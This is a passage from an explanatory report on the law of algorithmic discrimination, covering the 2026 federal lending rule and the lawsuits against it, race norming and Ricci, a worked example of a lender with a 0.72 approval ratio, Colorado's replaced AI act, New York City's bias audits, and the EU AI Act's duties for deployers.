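Two housing and lending nonprofits and two consultancies sued over the rule in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. One of their law firms is Relman Colfax, which monitored Upstart. The plaintiffs argue that the rule contradicts the statute, that the bureau allowed too little time for comment and failed to analyse the costs properly, and that its acting director holds office unlawfully. If they win only on procedure, the bureau could correct the process and reissue the same rule.

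Both consultancies help lenders test for discrimination, and one, SolasAI, makes software that reduces bias in credit models. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance complaint, they have already lost work because lenders are cutting back. The consultancies have a commercial interest in the case, and the complaint's opening account gives no figures, but demand could be expected to fall once the main federal reason for testing disappears.

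The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027 and that no hearing date has been set. The National Urban League (a civil rights organisation) and an association of community development groups filed a second lawsuit in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. Their lawyers announced it in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The rule remains in force unless a court strikes it down.

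### What still binds lenders

Intentional discrimination, including the deliberate use of a proxy, is still unlawful. But a lender that discovers a gap between groups and keeps its model does not necessarily intend the gap. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that discriminatory intent means acting because of the effect on a group, and that knowing about the effect is not enough.

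The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact in mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed repealing its disparate impact regulation, but the repeal would not overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 decision.

For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, state law is now the main protection against disparate impact. According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has a credit discrimination statute, though not all of them cover disparate impact. On the day the federal rule appeared, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful under state law. Massachusetts had already used its consumer protection law against Earnest's student loan model. However, the executive order also directed the Attorney General to look for grounds to challenge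 such state laws.

Borrowers can still sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and argue that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has misread it. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), courts interpret statutes themselves and do not have to defer to an agency's reading. However, the Act protects lenders that follow an official bureau rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. A borrower refused credit while the 2026 rule is in force could therefore lose the case even if the court agrees that the bureau misread the Act.

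A future administration could restore the effects test through a new rule. Claims under the Act generally have a five-year time limit, so a regulator appointed after the January 2029 inauguration could still examine loans refused in 2026. The good-faith defence would be an obstacle for that regulator too.

A national lender usually prefers to run one model everywhere, so the strictest states' laws also influence how it lends in other states. Greenberg Traurig warns such lenders against treating the rule as permission to stop monitoring. A lender that makes only unsecured loans in states without disparate impact laws faces much less legal risk.

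### Why a separate threshold for each race is unlawful

Group thresholds, which set a different score cutoff for each group, are the best-tested way to equalise error rates in a finished model. Under them, people with the same score can get different decisions because of their group.

During the 1980s, government job centres used an aptitude test that ranked each jobseeker only against members of the same racial group, so employers could receive different rankings for a Black applicant and a white applicant with the same raw score. Congress explicitly banned this practice, known as race norming, in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The Act made it unlawful to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

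The ban has no exception for correcting a biased test. If the invented call centre's tool counts as an employment-related test, which seems likely, interviewing group A at a threshold of 5 and group B at 3 would break the law. The ban does not mention age or disability, which other statutes cover.

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows that the problem extends beyond group thresholds. In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. On the lieutenant exam, 58% of white candidates, 32% of Black candidates and 20% of Hispanic candidates passed. The Black pass rate was just over half the white rate, far below the four-fifths line. The city discarded the results, and mostly white firefighters who had expected to be promoted sued the city.

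The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters by five votes to four because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence that it would lose a disparate impact case. A large gap in exam results was not enough, because the city would have lost only if the exams were unrelated to the job or it had refused an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative. An employer must therefore consider all three steps of the disparate impact test before it discards a result.

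The Court also discussed changing the weights of the written and oral parts and grouping similar scores into bands, two milder corrections that would have applied the same formula to every candidate. But it thought that adopting either after seeing the results, to raise minority candidates' scores, could break the 1991 ban. It did allow employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity.

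Credit law has no equivalent of the 1991 ban, but Regulation B forbids lenders from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction unless the law permits it. The CFPB states that directly considering a protected characteristic when evaluating an application is typically disparate treatment. A lender that estimated race from a surname and address would face the same problem, because it would be using a proxy on purpose. As a partial exception, the Act lets lenders use age in a statistically sound scoring system, but they may not count old age against an applicant.

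### Using group data only to choose a model

A lender can use group data less directly, as Upstart's monitor did. The lender uses estimates of past applicants' race only to choose between models or between thresholds that apply to everyone, so two new applicants with identical records always get the same decision.

Legal scholars disagree about whether it is legally safe to correct an algorithm after its results are known. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) describes *Ricci* as a serious obstacle to such corrections and recommends building fairness in beforehand. If that reading is right, deployers would have difficulty correcting bias, because they usually discover it only once a system is in use.

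Pauline Kim (2017) replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that this reading is too broad. New Haven had taken something from identifiable people who had studied for an exam and passed it under announced rules, which an employer does not do when it changes its algorithm for future applicants. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Kim also argued that many ways of using group data to remove bias are not disparate treatment.

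In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), Jason Bent thought that building race into a model's fairness constraints was riskier, but that employers could defend it as affirmative action. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-based admissions at Harvard has made that defence less secure.

Suppose that models A and B predict default equally well and each would approve 1,000 people, including 950 whom both would approve. A lender chooses B because it has a smaller racial gap. The lender then refuses 50 people whom A would have approved, and the white applicants among them could say that they lost a loan because of race. Kim's side can answer that nobody was entitled to model A, and that the lender had to choose between two equally good models on some basis.

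That answer is persuasive when the models are about equally accurate and the change affects only future applicants. It is weaker if the lender accepts a large loss of accuracy to reach a target ratio, because race is then the only explanation for accepting a loss it would normally refuse. The courts have given race-neutral changes some support. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to review a decision that let a Virginia public school keep new race-neutral admissions criteria, despite claims that officials had adopted them to change the school's racial make-up. But that case concerned the Constitution, and declining to hear a case sets no precedent.

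Lenders asked the bureau to confirm that they could keep using estimated race to test their decisions. It refused to add this to the rule, saying that the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it has no authority over other laws. Elsewhere in the rule, it quotes Justice Scalia's opinion in *Ricci*, in which he complains that disparate impact law puts "a racial thumb on the scales". The rule does not ban testing, but lenders have no official assurance that acting on the results is safe.

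The new wording on proxies creates a further risk because it covers an intention to advantage people as well as to disadvantage them. The risk is greater for a lender that adds a variable because it tracks race and raises one group's scores than for one that drops a variable because it adds nothing to predictions, which is a reason unrelated to race.

### A lender with an approval ratio of 0.72

Suppose a for-profit company makes unsecured personal loans in several states, including New York, using a vendor's model that it cannot retrain. The company approves everyone who scores at least 680. Last year it approved 1,000 of 2,000 white applicants (50%) and 360 of 1,000 Black applicants (36%), according to estimates of applicants' race. The ratio of the Black approval rate to the white approval rate is 0.72.

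Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large, but the ratio does not prove that the lender broke the law. The table shows how six possible responses would affect a similar set of future applicants.

| Response | White and Black applicants approved | Ratio | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model as it is | 1,000 and 360 | 0.72 | Tolerated by the federal bureau, but open to state claims |
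| Correct the lender's own software, which reports missing rent records as missed payments | 1,020 and 410 | 0.80 | Invited |
| Switch to another of the vendor's models that is equally accurate | 1,000 and 430 | 0.86 | Invited by state disparate impact law, tolerated by the federal bureau |
| Lower the threshold to 660 for everyone | 1,160 and 470 | 0.81 | Tolerated |
| Lower the threshold to 660 for Black applicants only | 1,000 and 470 | 0.94 | Forbidden |
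| Add points for living in a mostly Black neighbourhood, to raise Black approvals | 1,010 and 440 | 0.87 | Probably forbidden |

The lender should correct the software first, because doing so makes the records accurate and needs no justification based on race. It should then measure the gap again before doing anything else.

Switching models is the next best choice. It narrows the gap more than a lower common threshold would, predicts default as accurately as the current model and adds only 70 loans. The lender would be wise to record the accuracy comparison and apply the new model only to future applications. Re-scoring past applications to change their racial balance would look more like the corrections that the Court criticised in *Ricci*.

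The lower common threshold would produce 270 more loans. If 12% of those borrowers default and the lender breaks even at a 15% default rate, the change is profitable and has an ordinary business reason. If the lender breaks even at 10%, it would lose money to narrow the gap, and a rejected applicant's lawyer could more easily argue that race drove the decision. That argument would still be hard to win, because everyone faces the same threshold and nobody who qualified before would be rejected.

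The separate threshold brings the ratio closest to 1 but is plainly unlawful. The lender could no longer fix this by turning it into a special purpose programme for Black borrowers, because the lender is a for-profit company. It could instead offer better terms in low-income areas. Greenberg Traurig notes that the bureau still permits programmes based on geography or income if they do not use protected characteristics directly. The lender would need to choose those areas for their incomes, because choosing them for their racial make-up would again make location a proxy for race.

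If the loans were mortgages, the Fair Housing Act would apply in every state. A lender that knew about the equally accurate model and refused to use it would then be in a weak position, because it would already have produced the evidence for the third step of a claim against it.

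## Colorado's AI law and the duties placed on deployers

Discrimination law generally punishes an unjustified gap between groups once someone proves it, but doesn't require a deployer to look for one. In 2024 Colorado passed a law that would have made many deployers check for discrimination every year, then repealed it before it took effect. The replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires deployers to tell people about automated decisions but doesn't require them to test for bias. New York City already requires bias audits of hiring tools, though few employers appear to publish them. The EU will require deployers to suspend high-risk systems that threaten people's rights, but has postponed this duty until December 2027.

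### What the 2024 act would have required

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that were a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education, insurance, health care, and legal or essential government services. It did not list policing or sentencing, so it probably did not cover a tool like COMPAS.

Deployers would have had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", which the act defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on a protected attribute. In particular, a deployer had to:

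- run a risk-management programme that set out how it would find and reduce discrimination, and which staff were responsible
- complete an impact assessment every year, and within 90 days of a substantial change to the system
- review each system at least once a year to make sure it was not causing discrimination
- notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that it had.

Vendors had similar duties. If a deployer credibly reported that a system had discriminated, the vendor had 90 days to warn the attorney general and every other deployer it knew of. This requirement could have been the most useful part of the act for small employers, which often have too few applicants to detect a gap between groups themselves.

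The act left deployers a lot of discretion because it did not specify a fairness measure or a maximum gap. The invented call centre could have reported that its scores were calibrated and said little about its unequal error rates. The assessments were also exempt from public records requests. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the programme and the assessment if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data.

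### The objections and xAI's lawsuit

Businesses and many politicians thought the act would cost too much. Lisa Frizell, the Republican leader in the state senate, said it had a "chilling effect" and had driven some technology companies away, according to CBS News' *Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle* (2026). She gave no figures. Governor Jared Polis had signed the act with reservations, and legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026.

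The argument for the act was that it assigned testing to the organisations able to do it, since rejected applicants cannot do this testing themselves. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, counts the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments among the "important safety and testing requirements" that the state later removed.

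On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act, claiming that it violated free speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and denied equal protection (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, 2026). xAI said in its complaint that the act failed to adequately define terms such as "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination" (Mealey's, *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*). The act does not define "historical discrimination", and it defines "algorithmic discrimination" only by referring to what is "unlawful", so a deployer has to work out what other statutes forbid.

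The Justice Department (2026) joined the case two weeks later. It argued that the act violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact, and by exempting discrimination designed to advance diversity. The first argument depends on the federal government's wider claim that disparate impact liability is unconstitutional, since the act covered only effects that were already unlawful. The second argument overstates the exemption, which applied only to systems used solely to expand a pool of applicants or customers. An employer could have relied on the exemption to advertise jobs more widely, but probably not to choose among applicants.

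No court ruled on these arguments. On 27 April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the joint request of xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026). Under the order, xAI would file a new motion or an amended complaint within 28 days of Colorado adopting rules or a new law, according to HR Dive. The case was still open when Gibson summarised it on 1 June in *xAI v. Weiser* (2026).

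### What survived in the replacement

Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) on 14 May 2026, after the Senate passed it by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6. The table compares deployers' duties under the two acts.

| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Use reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes | No |
| Run a risk-management programme | Yes | No |
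| Assess impact and check for discrimination every year | Yes | No |
| Report discovered discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | No |
| Describe high-risk systems on a public website | Yes | No |
| Tell people beforehand that a system is in use | Yes | Yes, and a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explain an adverse decision | Main reasons, the system's contribution, and the type and source of data | The decision and the system's role, within 30 days; details of the data on request |
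| Let people correct wrong personal data | Yes | Yes, but not scores or predictions |
| Offer human review of an adverse decision | Where technically feasible | Where "commercially reasonable" |
| Keep records | Impact assessments, for three years after the system's last use | Proof of compliance, for three years after each decision |

The new act no longer requires deployers to give the main reasons for a decision. The call centre could tell a rejected applicant that software scored the application and that the centre interviewed only people above a certain score, without saying what lowered the applicant's score.

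The standard for human review is stricter than before. A reviewer must have the training and authority to overturn the decision, must consider the underlying evidence, and must not "default to the system output". These requirements address the tendency, seen in hiring experiments, to copy a biased recommendation. But they apply only when someone asks for a review, and the deployer can refuse if a review would not be commercially reasonable.

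The new act also covers more systems. It applies to any software that processes personal data and has more than a minimal influence on a decision in one of the listed fields. It also drops an exemption for banks, which Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) presents as an expansion of the law. But the old exemption was available only to banks under equivalent rules that made them audit their systems regularly for discrimination and reduce any they found, whereas the new act covers banks without requiring audits.

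Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Only the attorney general can enforce the duties in the table. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a deployer 60 days to correct a violation, unless correction is impossible or the violation was knowing or repeated. The law covers most of the state's large employers and lenders, but the legislature budgeted only $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

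The Colorado Attorney General's office must adopt the detailed rules by 1 January 2027, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The office held a hearing on the draft on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear. The office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

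### Whether disclosure would reveal a gap

If the call centre complies fully with the new act, it sends an explanation to each of the 610 applicants its tool rejected, 330 in group A and 280 in group B. Every letter is accurate, but none includes the tool's selection rates, which were 45% for group A and 30% for group B. The call centre does not have to calculate these rates, and applicants have no way to calculate them themselves.

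Human review would not close the gap either. If a tenth of the rejected applicants in each group asked for a review, and the reviewer correctly identified everyone who would succeed in the job, the call centre would interview about eight more people from group A and six more from group B. The ratio between the groups' selection rates would rise from 67% to 68%. The reviews would help those 14 people but would not change how the tool screens the next 1,000 applicants.

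Disclosure is much better at exposing faulty data. If the software misread the dates on foreign certificates, several applicants might ask what information it used and point out the same mistake. A careful employer would then look for a common cause and fix it for everyone.

Vendors' disclosures may also help. Vendors must describe a system's known limitations and risks. They must also tell deployers about updates likely to affect its results, which would prompt a careful deployer to repeat its bias tests. But a vendor that never tests for bias won't know of any to disclose, and the new act drops the 2024 requirement that vendors explain how they evaluated the system for discrimination.

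Goodwin argues that the new act's liability rules may still lead companies to test. In a discrimination case under existing state law, a court must divide fault between the vendor and the deployer. A contract cannot make either party cover the other's liability for the other's own discriminatory acts, unless the deployer used the system in a way the vendor never intended. Each side therefore has a reason to collect evidence that it acted carefully.

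This is plausible for large companies that expect lawsuits. The threat of a lawsuit is a weak incentive for other companies, because someone must first suspect discrimination and sue, and the notices give applicants little evidence of a gap between groups. The required records need not include results by group. A deployer may also fear that testing will produce evidence against it, a risk that the 2024 act reduced by making testing compulsory.

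### New York City's bias audits

Unlike Colorado's new act, New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires bias to be measured. An employer may not use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least 10 business days before using it.

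The summary gives each group's selection rate and its impact ratio, the ratio used in the four-fifths rule. For tools that produce scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The call centre would have to publish an impact ratio of 0.67 for group B. Audits report results by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, so they can reveal a problem that affects only Black women, for example. They do not have to cover age or disability, so they would not help the older applicants suing Workday.

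The law does not require an employer to act on a low ratio, relying instead on embarrassment and the threat of a discrimination lawsuit to prompt a correction. The audit also uses only selection rates, so it would have missed the new errors that arose when the call centre began hiring for home-working jobs.

Few employers appear to publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. This does not show that the other employers broke the law, since some may not have used automated hiring tools. Others may have decided that the law did not apply to them. New York City's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrides other conclusions, including human ones. An employer can say that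 its recruiters make the decision, and an outsider cannot easily check.

A New York State Comptroller audit published in December 2025 found clearer failures in the city's enforcement. The responsible city department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, whereas the auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Staff at the city's helpline misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls. Relying on complaints works badly when applicants do not know that a tool assessed them. Fines start at $500, but each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

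### When EU deployers must suspend a system

The EU's AI Act classifies systems for hiring, credit scoring and several uses in policing and justice as high-risk. The justice uses include assessing whether someone will reoffend, evaluating evidence, and helping judges research and apply the law. The Act bans predicting crime from profiling or personality traits alone.

Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor its performance, and ensure that any input data they control are relevant and representative. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Fundamental rights include freedom from discrimination, so evidence of a serious unjustified gap between groups could trigger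 this duty. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

None of the American laws here has an equivalent to the EU AI Act's duty to stop using a system. Such a duty would have mattered in the Netherlands, where the probation service kept using OxRec for about seven months after inspectors reported faults. But the Act does not say how large a gap between groups must be to trigger the duty, and a deployer that monitors only what the provider's instructions mention may never measure one. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but that minimum is too short to learn how the call centre's recruits performed after a year.

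Public bodies and lenders must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. Private employers generally do not have to.

Bias tests often require sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, and EU privacy law restricts the use of this data. The AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process it when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The original text gave this permission only to providers, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to deployers. This would help deployers whose provider does not test for bias affecting their applicants.

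Correcting a system can create legal duties. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on much heavier obligations. Adjusting a threshold as the instructions allow should be safe, but editing the activations of an open model might not be. Colorado's new act avoids this problem by counting a modification as substantial only if it changes the system's purpose.

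It is also unclear which simple statistical tools count as AI. In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) examine the question using OxRec, a tool for which people chose the variables and a standard statistical method set their weights. The Dutch inspectors decided that OxRec was AI because the method had learned from past offenders' outcomes. Bijlsma and colleagues find this reasoning convincing at first sight, but note that similar classical statistical methods are also common in credit scoring and ranking job applicants. A lender whose scoring formula fell outside the definition would have none of these duties.

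The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit and justice systems. Many systems now in use may remain exempt after that date, because the Act generally covers older systems only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

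### What California and Illinois add for employers

California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, make bias testing relevant in court but do not require it. When someone brings a discrimination claim, a court can consider whether the employer tested its system, how recent and thorough the tests were, what the results were and how the employer responded. An employer that finds a gap and corrects it is therefore in a better position than one that never tested. But to use this defence, it may have to reveal results its lawyers would rather keep privileged. Employers must also keep data from automated decisions for four years, long enough to compare many scores with later performance.

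A separate set of California rules, under the state's privacy law, starts on the same day as Colorado's new act (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). These rules let people opt out of some automated decisions. An employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out for hiring if it uses the system only to assess ability to do the job, and if the system works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The last two conditions give employers that rely on this exception a good reason to test their systems.

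Illinois has stricter rules on discriminatory results. Since January 2026, employers there may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, even unintentionally. They also may not use zip codes as a proxy for a protected attribute. An employer can comply with the zip code rule by removing zip codes from the system's inputs, but distance from the office could carry much of the same information.

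### Federal attempts to override state laws

In December 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which sets out a process for discouraging, challenging and possibly pre-empting (overriding with federal law) state AI laws, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). The order cannot pre-empt state laws by itself, so the administration needs Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

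The Colorado lawsuit was the first challenge to a state AI law that the Justice Department had joined, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July 2026 that, even after the repeal, a federal proposal aimed at state AI laws cited Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

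In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The White House published a framework for pre-emption legislation in March 2026, but Congress has not passed a general override of state AI laws. Deployers therefore still have to prepare for the Colorado and California rules that start on 1 January 2027.

The Justice Department has much less to challenge in Colorado's new act, because the act does not require anyone to prevent disparate impact. A company could still argue that compulsory notices violate free speech, but courts are usually more willing to let states require factual disclosures from businesses than other kinds of speech. The Illinois ban on discriminatory effects is more vulnerable to the department's equal protection argument, but it also gives employers the most direct reason to correct a gap in outcomes between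 groups.
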